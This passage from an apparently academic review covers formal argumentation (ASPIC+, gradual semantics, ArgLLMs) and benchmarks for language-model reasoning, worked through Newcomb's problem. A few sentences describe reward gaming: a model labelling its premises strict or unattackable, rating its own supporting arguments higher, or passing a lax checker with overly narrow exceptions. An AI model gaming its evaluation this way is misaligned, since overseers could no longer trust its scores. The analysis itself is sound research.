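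The step in *a* from "one-boxers end up rich" to "take one box" also looks like an appeal to evidence about something the player can't affect. If so, the premises of *d* support an undercut against *a* as well. The program then rejects both *a* and *c* and accepts *b*, so the verdict changes from undecided to two-boxing. A one-boxer could reply that *a* is about which way of choosing pays best and doesn't rely on evidence in this sense. The arrows alone don't show that the verdict can depend on this point.

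### Rationality postulates

Deriving attacks from content doesn't guarantee sensible results. Caminada and Amgoud (2007), in *On the evaluation of argumentation formalisms*, found that several systems with strict and defeasible rules led to very unintuitive conclusions. They proposed conditions, known as rationality postulates, that any such system should meet:

- *Direct consistency*: the accepted conclusions do not contradict one another.
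- *Closure*: whatever follows from accepted conclusions by strict rules is also accepted.
- *Indirect consistency*: nothing contradictory follows from the accepted conclusions by strict rules.

A small moral theory shows how a system can violate them. A certain lie would save a life but break a promise. Under one defeasible rule, an act that would save a life is required, and under another, an act that would break a promise is forbidden. Under two strict rules, whatever is required is permitted, and whatever is forbidden is not permitted.

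The program can build arguments that the lie is required, permitted, forbidden and not permitted. "Permitted" and "not permitted" contradict each other, but both come from strict rules, so neither can be rebutted. "Required" and "forbidden" are not formal opposites. The program therefore finds no attacks and accepts all four arguments, which violates direct consistency. If it had skipped the two strict steps, it would have accepted only "required" and "forbidden". That set is directly consistent but violates the other two postulates.

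Adding the reverse of each strict rule fixes the problem. Under the new rules, whatever is not permitted is not required, and whatever is permitted is not forbidden. The argument from the promise now extends to "the lie is not required", which rebuts the conclusion that it is required. The argument from saving a life likewise extends to "the lie is not forbidden", which rebuts the conclusion that it is forbidden. If neither argument is stronger, the grounded extension leaves the moral question undecided. Modgil and Prakken prove that ASPIC+ satisfies the postulates under all four standard semantics if the strict rules have such reversals, the axioms are consistent, and the preferences meet some fairly mild conditions.

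The postulates can show that a calculus is faulty even when no one knows whether the lie is permissible. But they don't detect bad premises, so a consistent theory built on absurd premises still satisfies them.

### Is abstraction a mistake?

*Abstraction in Argumentation* (Prakken and de Winter, 2018) shows, with examples from the research literature, that drawing a graph straight from prose can go wrong in ways that are hard to notice. In one example, Tom proposes a hike. Ben objects that it is cloudy and that clouds are a sign of rain. Tom replies that the clouds are early mist and the day will be sunny. Dan says the clouds aren't mist but won't grow, so it will stay dry and the hike can go ahead.

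Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex had modelled this as a chain in which each argument attacks the one before. Dan's argument defeats Tom's reply, so Ben's objection stands and the hike is cancelled, although Dan was in favour of it. They concluded that Dung's notion of defence can't represent support, and added a separate relation for it. Prakken and de Winter rebuild the example in ASPIC+ and find a simpler fault. Dan's claim that it will stay dry contradicts Ben's claim that it will rain, so the chain was missing an attack. With the attacks in place, some preferred extensions include the conclusion that the hike should go ahead, and others include the conclusion that it should be cancelled. This seems right, since nobody has settled whether it will rain.

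Their second example, from Hunter, is medical. One argument says that a patient's symptoms indicate a cold, and the other that influenza is a possible diagnosis because it is common at the moment. Hunter gave them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and had only the second attack the other, to show that a weaker argument can attack a stronger one without being attacked back. Prakken and de Winter could find no reading of the arguments that fits both the probabilities and the one-way attack. If the second argument undercuts the first, the one-way attack is right, but the premises of both arguments are practically certain, so the probabilities make no sense. If the arguments conclude "cold" and "influenza", they attack each other. The 10% figure then also yields a third argument, that the patient has a 90% chance of *not* having influenza, and this defeats the second.

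Adding preferences to an abstract graph creates a similar risk. Modgil and Prakken discuss a case in which an expert argues that a violin is a Stradivarius and therefore expensive, and a three-year-old says that it isn't a Stradivarius. The child's argument attacks the expert's, but the attack fails because the expert is more reliable. If the graph contains no attack in the other direction, both arguments may be accepted, even though they contradict each other. In ASPIC+, the expert's argument has the sub-argument "this is a Stradivarius", which attacks and defeats the child's argument.

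The same kind of analysis helps explain why most of Cramer and Guillaume's participants saw mutual attacks in the story about Alex's car. The objection "The battery is working" contradicts the premise that the battery isn't working, and if that premise is an ordinary one, it also contradicts the objection.

Defenders of abstraction can answer that these are faults in particular graphs. Caminada points out in *Rationality Postulates* that Dung's arguments are abstract rather than atomic, meaning that they have internal structure but the theory sets it aside. This abstraction is useful. Rienstra, van der Torre and Yu (2025), in *Reasoning Alignment for Agentic AI*, note that several different logics for defeasible reasoning all translate into Dung's graphs, so a single method of computing extensions works for all of them. ASPIC+ also relies on such a graph for its last step.

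Prakken and de Winter accept most of this, and they think abstract graphs can be very useful when combined with an account of what the arguments say. But they object that a graph drawn without analysing the original arguments ignores information that is available in any real application. This objection seems right, and it matters a great deal if the graph will be used to produce a score.

### Turning prose into premises and rules

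Language models write prose, so someone has to translate it before ASPIC+ can assess it. Several recent systems use a language model to do this and leave the conflicts to a solver. *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık et al., 2026) describes one of them, LLM-ASPIC+, in which a language model does the grounding and initial reasoning, and an ASPIC+ component then resolves the conflicts. *LOGicalThought* (Nananukul, Zhang et al., 2025) uses a model to turn long guidelines into a logical form that allows for exceptions, and reports an overall improvement of 11.84% on four benchmarks and up to 5.5% on defeasible reasoning. Guidelines are probably a favourable case, since the people who wrote them were already trying to write rules.

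*Discourse Based Argumentation Analysis for LLM Verification* (Galitsky, 2025) introduces ValidArgLLM, which checks a model's answer against a formal reconstruction of the reasoning. It uses sentence structure to decide which rules are strict. For example, an answer might say that a patient must start antibiotics for bacterial pneumonia because an X-ray shows signs of it. The main clause becomes a strict rule from pneumonia to antibiotics, and the supporting clause becomes a defeasible rule from the X-ray to pneumonia. If the solver finds that the model's claim is defeated, ValidArgLLM flags the answer.

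Galitsky tested this on three sets of 1,000 question-answer pairs, half of which had incompatible details added. The scores are F1, which combines the share of flagged answers that were faulty (precision) with the share of faulty answers that the system flagged (recall).

| Test set | GPT-5 alone | With ValidArgLLM | With strengths based on sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
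| Medicine | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Everyday inference | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |

These gains look large partly because the baseline is weak. A program that flagged every answer would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.67. GPT-5 alone scored below 0.67 on all three sets, and on the third the full system only matched that score.

Galitsky's method also fits conceptual questions poorly because it allows main clauses to become strict facts. In "take both boxes, because the contents are already fixed", the main clause is the recommendation in dispute, and making it a strict fact would mean that no argument could attack it.

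Other systems extract less. In *The Argument is the Explanation*, Cakar and Kristensson (2026) fine-tuned a model to find the claims and premises in student essays. The model reached an F1 of 0.94 for individual words and 0.87 for exact boundaries. On about 290 short texts in which people had already marked the claims, their best model reached 0.81 at deciding whether one claim supports another, attacks it or does neither. They chose a version of assumption-based argumentation because ASPIC+ would have made the classification much harder. Their choice avoids, among others, the distinction between rebutting and undercutting, which the Newcomb reconstruction depends on.

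A second model can review the resulting graphs, but it also makes mistakes. In *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, Bąba and Chudziak (2026) inserted defects, such as circular support, into 112 graphs that people had annotated. Gemini 3.7 Flash detected at least 93% of each type of defect in all three runs. It also objected to 11 of the 112 correct originals, and changed its verdict on 6.2% of the 112 when shown the same input again. It objected to 13.8% of the originals with exceptions, which represent undercuts in this format, and to 5.6% of those without. It sometimes mistook a premise that blocks an argument for one that supports it.

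Bąba and Chudziak recommend checking a graph's structure with ordinary programs, which do it exactly and in about a millisecond. A solver could then check whether the main claim survives the attacks on it. But no exact tool can check whether the graph matches the text.

### Why a faithful formalisation is a matter of interpretation

*Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three encyclopedia articles on moral theory. A language model extracted arguments and rewrote them with explicit premises and conclusions. Experts rejected about a third of these because the paraphrase was unfaithful, the premises didn't justify the conclusion, or the conclusion was trivial. Twelve other models then had to recover the conclusion from the premises or the premises from the conclusion, and their F1 scores ranged from 0.39 to 0.51.

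Much of the shortfall came from how the researchers set and marked the task. When they told Claude Opus 4.5 how many premises to find, its score on those questions rose from 0.51 to 0.66. A model could score zero for splitting "deception and breaking promises are wrong" into two claims, although together they mean the same thing. The marks, given by a language model, agreed only moderately with a human rater's (kappa 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Removing the source passage barely lowered the scores and often raised them, which suggests that the models had already learned these well-known arguments. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well models would formalise an unfamiliar argument.

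Better marking would help, but prose often leaves open what the correct formalisation is. In the table above, the step in *b* from fixed contents to taking both boxes is a defeasible rule. Someone could instead supply an unstated premise, such as "always take the option that does better whatever the boxes contain", and make the step strict. Both are fair readings of the same sentence. If we leave *d* out for the moment, they give different verdicts:

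- If the step is a defeasible rule, *c* undercuts it and nothing attacks *c*. Argument *b* fails, and the program accepts one-boxing.
- If the step is strict, *c* has to attack the added premise, which attacks *c* back. Unless someone ranks the two, the choice is undecided.

The sentence doesn't show which reading its author intended, and many authors have probably never considered the difference. Checking the reading against expert reconstructions doesn't fully solve this, since experts also have to choose one. Kierans and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem in their benchmark, where a single model did all the initial interpretation.

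A defender of formalisation could say that this is its main benefit. A two-boxer who sees the table can say which reading is right, and the discussion can then move to the premise that the two sides dispute. This works well when the people who made the arguments can correct the reconstruction, but less well when a model is scored automatically and nobody is there to correct it. A model that formalises its own reasoning and is rewarded for acceptance can earn the reward by adding an unattacked argument, or by labelling its premises as axioms and its rules as strict so that nothing can attack them.

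Rienstra and colleagues propose using formal argumentation at an earlier stage, to specify how an AI agent should reason. Their reasoning alignment diagrams show two routes from the same input to the same output. One is the specification, and the other goes through arguments, attacks and extensions to explain the result.

Rienstra and colleagues' main theorem concerns a very cautious way of revising beliefs. Suppose an agent believes that a file is a backup and that all backups can be deleted, and then learns that this file can't be deleted. Under the specification, the agent takes the largest sets of old beliefs that don't imply that the file can be deleted, and keeps only what they have in common. There are two such sets, each containing one of the old beliefs, so the agent drops both and keeps only the new information. Under the argumentation method, the agent builds arguments from the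 old and new beliefs together and finds the stable extensions. There are again two, each combining the new information with one old belief, so they share only the new information. Rienstra and colleagues prove that the two methods give the same result for any finite, consistent set of beliefs.

The proof covers only symbolic reasoning. They suggest that the diagrams could also specify agents with learned components, though someone would still have to translate those components' output into formulas. The method must also start from a specification, which evidential and causal decision theorists would write differently for an agent facing Newcomb's problem.

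## Argument graphs written and weighted by language models

A language model can also write the whole graph. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2025) introduced a method for this, called ArgLLMs, in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*. A model writes short arguments for and against a claim and gives each a number that determines how much it counts, and a fixed formula turns the numbers into a verdict. Each argument is a sentence, so nobody has to break it into premises and rules as they would in ASPIC+.

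### From a claim to a number

An ArgLLM works in three steps:

1. The model writes arguments about the claim. In the smallest version it writes one for and one against. In a deeper version it then writes one for and one against each of those, so the graph has seven arguments including the claim.
2. The model rates each argument between 0% and 100%, according to how well it supports or refutes its target and how accurate it is. This rating is the *base score*, the argument's strength before any other argument affects it.
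3. A program computes the claim's final strength. If the result is above 0.5, the verdict is "true".

The graph contains attacks, as in Dung's theory, and also *support* relations, in which one argument counts in favour of another. A *gradual semantics* is a rule that gives each argument a numerical strength instead of accepting or rejecting it. Freedman and colleagues mainly use one called DF-QuAD (discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate).

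DF-QuAD first combines all the attackers of an argument into one number, A, and all its supporters into another, S. Both use the same formula, where v₁ to vₙ are the strengths being combined:

F(v₁, …, vₙ) = 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)…(1 − vₙ)

If there is nothing to combine, the result is 0. An argument with base score τ then has this final strength:

- τ + (1 − τ)(S − A), if S is at least as large as A
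- τ − τ(A − S), if A is larger

Stronger support moves the argument part of the way towards 1, and stronger attack moves it part of the way towards 0.

Suppose the claim is that a player should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and it has a neutral base score of 0.5. The model writes one supporter, "The contents are already fixed", and gives it a base score of 0.8. It writes one attacker, "People who take one box end up rich", and gives it 0.6. Nothing attacks or supports these two arguments, so they keep their base scores. The claim's strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.60, and the verdict is "true".

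In a deeper graph, the program starts with the outermost arguments and works inwards. Suppose the model replies to the attacker that evidence about something you cannot affect is no reason to act, and rates this reply at 0.5. The attacker's strength falls to 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, and the claim's strength rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.75. The reply halves the attacker's strength, whereas under Dung's semantics an unanswered reply would have defeated the attacker outright.

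### A verdict that flips on a repetition

Now suppose that instead of that reply, the model writes a second attacker, "People who take both boxes usually leave with only $1,000", and also rates it 0.6. This restates the first attacker, since both say only that the predictor is usually right. But the combined attack is now 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84, and the claim's strength is 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.84 − 0.8) = 0.48. The verdict changes to "false", although the second attacker adds no new consideration.

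The formula treats the two attackers like independent events. If two independent events each have a 60% chance of happening, there is an 84% chance that at least one of them does. This is a sensible way to combine two separate objections, but not an objection and its paraphrase. However many paraphrases the model adds, the combined attack can't exceed 1, so the claim can't fall below 0.40.

Some other rules do worse. In the quadratic energy semantics, which the paper's extended version (2024) also tests, the program adds up the strengths of the supporters and subtracts those of the attackers to get a total, E. The claim's strength then moves a fraction E²/(1 + E²) of the way towards 1 if E is positive, or towards 0 if E is negative. In the example, the claim has a strength of 0.52 with one attacker and 0.43 with two, and it approaches 0 as more copies of the attacker are added.

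Max-based semantics, one of several that *Impact Measures for Gradual Argumentation Semantics* (2024) compares, favours the quality of attackers over their number. Only the strongest attacker counts, so repeating an objection has no effect, but neither does adding an independent objection that is no stronger. No formula that uses only the attackers' strengths can get both cases right. If two attackers each have a strength of 0.6, the input is the same whether or not one repeats the other, so someone has to recognise the repetition from the text.

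Models are likely to repeat themselves when they write the arguments. *Argument Collapse* (2026) compares essays by people and by models on the same public debates, and finds that separately generated model essays repeatedly make the same arguments. In *ARGORA*, Jin, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a system in which several model "experts" discuss a question, and they note that near-duplicates often push strengths to their limits. To prevent this, they measure how similar each new statement is to those already in the graph and discard it if it is too similar.

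Unfortunately, similar wording is a poor guide to repetition. *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?* (2026) examines 200 pairs of statements from the most similar tenth in a set of model debates. A language model classified only 28.5% of the pairs as restatements. Another 35.0% were rebuttals and 36.5% were refinements. This makes sense, because a rebuttal usually repeats the words of whatever it denies. A strict filter could therefore delete the replies that a graph most needs. (People checked only 20 of the 200 labels, so the percentages are rough.)

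It also isn't clear that removing repetitions improves accuracy. In *MArgE*, Ng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had three small models write arguments about factual claims and then combined their graphs. Merging similar arguments from different models lowered accuracy by an average of 0.8 percentage points. Perhaps an argument that several models produce separately is more likely to be right, so counting it more than once helps. I would be wary of relying on this for Newcomb's problem, because models trained on the same philosophy would presumably repeat the same points whether or not they were good.

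Repetition also distorts measures of which arguments mattered. Jin and colleagues delete one link at a time and recompute the result. In the Newcomb graph with one attacker, deleting its link raises the claim by 0.30, from 0.60 to 0.90. With two copies of the attacker, deleting either link raises the claim by only 0.12, from 0.48 to 0.60. Each copy therefore looks less important than the single attacker did, even though the two together lower the claim by more, 0.42.

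### Accuracy on claims with known answers

Freedman and colleagues tested ArgLLMs on three datasets of 500 claims, half true and half false. TruthfulClaim covers common misconceptions, StrategyClaim requires several steps of reasoning, and MedClaim comes from medical licensing questions. They ran seven models on all three datasets, from Gemma 7B to GPT-4o mini, and ran the larger GPT-4o only on MedClaim. For comparison, they asked each model directly whether the claim was true, asked for its confidence as a percentage, or had it reason step by step first (chain of thought). In the ArgLLMs, the claim's base score was either 0.5 or the model's confidence in the claim.

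The table shows the average over the 22 combinations of model and dataset. Guessing would score 50%.

| Method | Average accuracy | GPT-4o on MedClaim |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 67.3% | 85% |
| Confidence in the claim | 66.4% | 82% |
| Chain of thought | 68.9% | 85% |
| ArgLLM, claim starts at 0.5, one layer | 61.0% | 74% |
| ArgLLM, claim starts at 0.5, two layers | 62.2% | 76% |
| ArgLLM, claim starts at model's confidence, one layer | 66.7% | 83% |
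| ArgLLM, claim starts at model's confidence, two layers | 66.0% | 80% |

When the verdict depended on the arguments alone, ArgLLMs were clearly less accurate than asking the model directly. They matched it only when the claim's starting score was the model's own confidence in the claim, and they were then almost exactly as accurate as that confidence alone. The formula helps explain this, because if the model is 90% confident in a claim, the attackers have to outweigh the supporters by more than 0.44 to bring its score below 0.5.

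Freedman and colleagues describe the accuracy of ArgLLMs as comparable to that of chain of thought. They consider the main benefit to be that an ArgLLM's verdict follows from the graph by a formula anyone can check, whereas a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. This is a real advantage, but the formula explains only the last step, not why the model rated one argument 0.8 and another 0.6.

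Later studies also found that the claim's starting score matters a great deal. In experiments by Ng and colleagues, GPT-4o mini rated the arguments that the smaller models wrote. Having it rate the claim as well raised accuracy by 13.3 points on average, far more than any other change they tried.

In *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, Han, Xiong and Ma (2026) used newer models on six datasets of debates and discussions, where the task was to predict, for example, which side won. ArgLLMs with a neutral starting score were right 65.7% of the time with one layer of arguments and 64.6% with two, compared with 74.4% when the model was asked directly. Their own system, which writes arguments from each speaker's perspective and takes its starting score from a second model, was right 78.4% of the time. The second model alone was right 77.0% of the time, and the system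 with a neutral starting score was right 74.8% of the time. The arguments helped most when the second model was unsure. When it was at least 80% confident, the arguments corrected 25 errors and introduced 33.

One of their comparisons does favour the calculus. A language model given the same graph, ratings and starting score judged the outcome correctly 75.1% of the time, 3.3 points less than the calculus. So a fixed rule may combine arguments better than a model that reads them, even if the arguments add little to the model's first opinion.

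All these tasks had known answers, which the researchers needed to choose their prompts as well as to score the results. Before their main experiments, Freedman and colleagues tried nine combinations of prompts for writing and rating arguments. With one layer and a neutral starting score, Mixtral's accuracy on the same 200 TruthfulClaim claims ranged from 56% to 77%, depending on the prompts. They kept the combination with the best average accuracy across models and datasets.

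Nobody can choose prompts this way for Newcomb's problem. If one prompt leads to 0.60 and another to 0.48, a developer has no accuracy figure for deciding which to trust. The developer could choose prompts using factual claims and hope they also work for philosophical ones, but these studies don't test whether a model that rates medical arguments well also rates philosophical arguments well. The starting score is also hard to choose. The model's confidence in two-boxing is the opinion that the arguments are supposed to test, so 0.5 seems the natural choice, but ArgLLMs did worst with that setting.

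### Who sets the base scores

A critic can therefore object that the judgement is made when the model sets the base scores, and that the calculated strengths only reflect the model's opinion. In the Newcomb graph, suppose that an evidential decision theorist, who counts the wealth of one-boxers as a reason to take one box, rates the attacker 0.9, and a causal decision theorist, who doesn't, rates it 0.1. Even if both rate the supporter 0.8, the claim's strength is 0.45 for the first and 0.85 for the second, and the formula does nothing to resolve their disagreement.

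Part of the problem is that a single rating covers both whether an argument is true and whether it bears on the claim. Han and colleagues separate the two, using the base score for the argument's truth and a weight on the link for its relevance. This raised their system's accuracy from 76.7% to 78.4%. In the Newcomb graph, the weight on the link from "people who take one box end up rich" to the claim would represent the dispute as a single visible number, but someone would still have to choose it.

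Base scores don't have to come from the model that wrote the arguments. *From User Preferences to Base Score Extraction Functions in Gradual Argumentation* (2026) lists earlier systems that took them from experts, fixed criteria or votes, and proposes deriving them from one user's preferences. For a conceptual question, these options again raise the problem of whose opinion to use. In the data-management system of *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026), the agent that writes an argument also sets its base score, and the paper warns against reading the resulting strengths as calibrated probabilities. If a model set its own base scores in training and was rewarded for the strength of its claim, it could increase that strength by rating its supporting arguments higher.

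More elaborate ways of getting a rating from a model haven't helped much. In *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models*, Zhou, Dejl and colleagues (2025) compared simply asking for a rating with three methods that sample ten outputs and measure how much they agree. Asking was the best method in 25 of 36 settings and never significantly worse than the best. The models were small, and they ran each experiment only once. The comparison also required knowing whether each claim was true, but not labels for the individual arguments.

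Another option is to train the scoring model. In *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2026) did this using claims labelled true, false or uncertain. For each claim, they ran DF-QuAD on the model's ratings, compared the result with the correct label, and adjusted the model to reduce the error. Accuracy on 750 test claims rose from 58.5% to 67.7%, compared with 65.9% for a model trained to give the label directly.

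However, the ratings became worse at ordering arguments by quality. On sets of arguments written to range from strong to weak, the rank correlation with the intended order fell from 0.88 to 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement. Further training on such rankings and on giving paraphrases the same score raised the correlation to 0.92, but accuracy on the 750 claims fell back to 58.4%. On a second dataset the two versions were about equally accurate, so this isn't a general trade-off. The intended rankings, which GPT-5 produced and another model checked, may also contain errors. Still, the first result suggests that ratings can produce better verdicts while becoming a worse measure of the arguments.

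The researchers used the "uncertain" label for contested factual claims, such as whether robots in manufacturing improve product quality, and excluded claims about what people should do. Their system returns "uncertain" for any strength between one third and two thirds. If the label were extended to conceptual questions, both 0.60 and 0.48 in the Newcomb example would count as uncertain, so the repetition would no longer change the verdict. But the verdict would then show only that the question is contested, which was already known.

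### Correcting the graph

Defenders of ArgLLMs can accept that the base scores are opinions and reply that the graph lets users correct them. In one of the examples from Freedman and colleagues, Mixtral wrongly rejected a claim from StrategyClaim after rating a partly fallacious attacking argument 0.9. Lowering that score to 0.5 changes the verdict to "true". Arguing with a chatbot might also change its verdict, but isn't guaranteed to.

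For DF-QuAD, Freedman and colleagues prove two guarantees, which they call contestability:

- Raising the base score of an argument in favour of the claim never lowers the claim's strength, and raising that of an argument against it never increases it.
- Adding an argument in favour never lowers the claim's strength, and adding one against never increases it.

An argument is in favour of the claim if the path from it to the claim contains an even number of attacks, so an argument that attacks an attacker of the claim is in favour. The proof follows a change along this path, where each support preserves the direction of the change and each attack reverses it. This works because the graphs are trees, so each argument has only one path to the claim.

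The word "never" allows for corrections that have no effect. If one attacker has a strength of 1, the combined attack is 1 regardless of the other attackers' strengths, so lowering their scores changes nothing. The quadratic energy semantics satisfies a stricter version, in which every such change moves the result, at least if no scores are exactly 0 or 1. But under this version, every added attacker must lower the claim's strength, even one that only rephrases another. A user who wants the stricter version without counting repetitions therefore has to remove them first.

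These guarantees cover the direction of a change, not whether it is an improvement. In the StrategyClaim example, the known answer shows that the user was right. Newcomb's problem has no agreed answer, and the theorem holds for corrections from either side. In the original graph, a one-boxer could lower the supporter from 0.8 to 0.5, which gives 0.45, while a two-boxer could lower the attacker from 0.6 to 0.2, which gives 0.80.

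A user could even choose the desired answer first and then look for weights that produce it. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (2025) studies when there are link weights that give a claim a chosen strength, and how to find them. In the original Newcomb graph, varying the weights on the two links between 0 and 1 can give the claim any strength from 0.20 to 0.90.

As with ASPIC+ reconstructions, the reply is stronger when people use the graph to find where they disagree than when it is used to score a model. *ArgLLM-App* (2026) presents an interactive system that displays such graphs. Freedman and colleagues left studies with human users to future work in both their 2025 and 2026 papers, so whether people's corrections improve the verdicts is an open question.

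## Benchmarks whose answers are computed from an argument graph

The status of each argument in a given graph under a given semantics can be calculated, whereas nobody can mark an ArgLLM's verdict on Newcomb's problem. Several research groups use this to build tests with exact answers. A program generates an argument graph, computes which arguments stand, and turns the graph into text. The researchers then ask a language model which arguments stand. They can keep generating new questions, so a model can't rely on memorised answers, and they can make the questions harder by using larger graphs.

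### Witnesses who accuse each other of lying

Steging and colleagues turn graphs without cycles into puzzles about testimony. The rule is that "witnesses should be believed unless there is testimony that they are lying". In one puzzle, four people testify:

- Alice says that the train is late.
- Bob says that Alice is lying.
- Charlie says that Alice is lying.
- Dan says that Charlie is lying.

The answer to "Should we believe that the train is late?" is no. Nobody accuses Bob or Dan, so their testimony stands. Dan defeats Charlie, but Bob's accusation against Alice is still unanswered.

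GPT-4o answered yes. It reasoned from Alice to Charlie to Dan, concluded that Dan had rescued Alice, and left Bob out of the last step. It answered correctly when given the same statements in reverse order.

The difficulty depends on the number of witnesses and how their accusations branch. Steging and colleagues generated 2,500 puzzles from simple chains of 1 to 25 witnesses and another 2,540 from branching graphs of up to 15 witnesses, in which one or more separate chains lead to the first witness. That witness's claim stands only if each chain has an even number of members. This is uncommon, so the correct answer to the branching puzzles is nearly always no. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, and its bottom row is the score of a program that always outputs "no".

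| Model | Chains | Branching | Branching, statements shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 54.4% | 74.6% | 83.4% |
| GPT-4o | 72.3% | 51.8% | 75.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 64.6% | 46.5% | 75.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 60.3% | 58.5% | 79.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 58.8% | 33.6% | 61.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.3% | 86.8% | 89.7% |
| Always "no" | 48.0% | 91.1% | 91.1% |

None of the six models did better on the branching puzzles than always answering "no", because they believed the first witness too readily. On the chains, GPT-4o was right 92% of the time when the correct answer was yes and about 51% of the time when it was no. Models often justified believing the first witness by pointing out that nobody had produced further evidence for the accusation. That reasoning breaks the puzzle's rule, though it would be fairly sensible with real witnesses.

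The rule is slightly ambiguous. If Bob accuses Alice of lying and Charlie accuses Bob of lying, there is still testimony against Alice, so on a literal reading we shouldn't believe her. The answer in the key is that we should, because Charlie defeats Bob. The ambiguity probably doesn't explain many of the errors, since the models answered yes too often and a literal reading would have the opposite effect.

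These models date from 2024. The seventh, o1-preview, was an early model trained to reason at length. It solved all 75 chains it attempted, sometimes by using the fact that the answer depends only on whether the number of witnesses is odd or even. It also solved 91.6% of 262 branching puzzles that GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet had got wrong. All 22 of its errors were claims it accepted but should have rejected.

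### Problems with premises and rules

Deveci and colleagues built a broader test, ArgGYM, from ASPIC+ theories. It has 1,440 problems of 12 kinds, at 15 levels of complexity. In six of the kinds, the model has to work out something about a theory, such as which claims are justified, overruled or undecided, or where the support for a claim fails. In the other six, it has to change the theory, for example by adding rules that overturn a claim. A program then applies the change and recomputes the result, so any change that works gets credit. A separately written ASPIC+ program matched the stored status of every claim in 11,400 checks, so errors in the answer key are unlikely to matter much.

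An answer counts as a success only if all of it is right. The table gives success rates for some of the 18 models, each at its best reasoning setting.

| Model | All levels | Levels 1–5 | Levels 11–15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82.4% | 88.1% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 62.9% | 76.7% | 49.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 45.0% | 57.5% | 35.0% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 39.3% | 58.8% | 26.2% |
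| GPT-OSS 120B | 29.0% | 45.2% | 16.0% |

As the theories grow, models still get most individual claims right but rarely all of them. When Qwen3.5 27B had to give the status of several claims, its partial-credit score fell from 95.1 at the lowest levels to 84.5 at the highest, while its rate of fully correct answers fell from 72.5% to 10.0%. Mistakes were more common for claims with long derivations and for claims whose correct status was "undecided". The number of claims in the question mattered less. Even Gemini 3.8 Flash gave a complete diagnosis of a claim's failure in only 57.5% of cases.

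Deveci and colleagues didn't test Claude or OpenAI's proprietary GPT models. *DeFAb* (Cooper, Sadhu and Velasquez, 2026) tested some of these on a related task, in which a model repairs a small theory about biology by supplying a missing fact or rule or by adding an exception. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol solved all 336 problems, but so did a simple program, because the checker accepts exceptions that are far too narrow. If a penguin refutes the rule that birds fly, a model can pass by exempting only that penguin and leaving the rule in place for all other penguins. The four other models failed 1,054 times in total, but only 36 of those failures were properly formed answers with faulty logic. In the rest, the model broke the required format or ran out of space. Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved 133 problems with one style of prompt and all 336 with another.

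So the best recent models can follow these rules well, at least on small theories, but they may still have trouble revising their conclusions. *DERELAB* (2026) tests models on conversations in which new information arrives turn by turn, and a program verifies the correct conclusion at each step. When reasoning with default rules, nearly all the models accepted evidence for their existing conclusions more readily than evidence against them.

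### Ranking the arguments in real debates

Generated puzzles state every attack outright, but in a real debate the reader has to work out which arguments answer which. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues, 2025) used debates whose argument graphs people had already drawn. Nineteen came from DebatePedia, an online collection of arguments for and against proposals, and had 13 arguments on average. The others were the three acts of the play *Twelve Angry Men*, with 39, 33 and 11 arguments. Four models received only the text of the arguments, in their original order, and ranked them from strongest to weakest.

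The researchers compared each ranking with the one QuAD computed from the graph. QuAD is the forerunner of the DF-QuAD formula that ArgLLMs use. With a plain request, the average rank correlation was 0.11 on both sets of debates. When the prompt included three worked examples and told the models to list the attacks and supports before ranking, the average rose to 0.46 on DebatePedia and 0.35 on the play. The models also identified attacks and supports more accurately with worked examples.

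Length and order both affected the correlation. With the best prompt, it was 0.43 for the shortest act of the play and 0.33 for the longest. The researchers also rearranged the debates for one model, Llama 3 70B, without changing which arguments attacked or supported which. With the same prompt, its correlation fell from 0.45 to 0.34 on DebatePedia and from 0.35 to 0.17 on the play. The model had apparently relied partly on the natural order of the conversation. All the models tested are now old, so these figures are weak evidence about current ones.

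The bigger problem is that the answer key doesn't account for the quality of the arguments. The datasets contain no initial strengths, so Sanayei and colleagues gave every argument a base score of 0.5. An argument that nobody attacks or supports keeps that score. An argument with one unanswered attacker falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25. If another argument attacks that attacker, the attacker falls to 0.25 and the original argument recovers to 0.5 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.375. An excellent argument with one weak objection therefore ranks below a weak argument that received no replies.

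The prompt told the models to consider the arguments' logical strength as well as their relations. A model that did this well and discounted the feeble objection would score lower for it. Sanayei and colleagues chose QuAD partly because earlier research suggested its principles match human judgment, but in the larger study by Petrović and colleagues, few people's ratings followed even simple reinstatement. A low correlation with QuAD is therefore only weak evidence that a model judges arguments badly.

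*Natural Language Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Gemechu, Ruiz-Dolz and colleagues, 2025) tests only whether models recognise the structure of an argument, not how well they score its strength. Its ART dataset has 112,212 multiple-choice questions, made by removing part of an argument from a real text, such as a premise or an intermediate conclusion, and asking which of five candidates belongs there. GPT-4o, the best model overall, averaged about 54 out of 100 on chains of reasoning and 27 on premises that support several conclusions. Most of the other models scored close to zero when two consecutive steps were missing.

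Even on these benchmarks, a model can score high without following the argument. GPT-4o scored 90 on chains from scientific papers. These papers were much longer than the other texts, so the wrong options came from more distant passages, and a model could often rule them out by topic.

### What a correct answer measures

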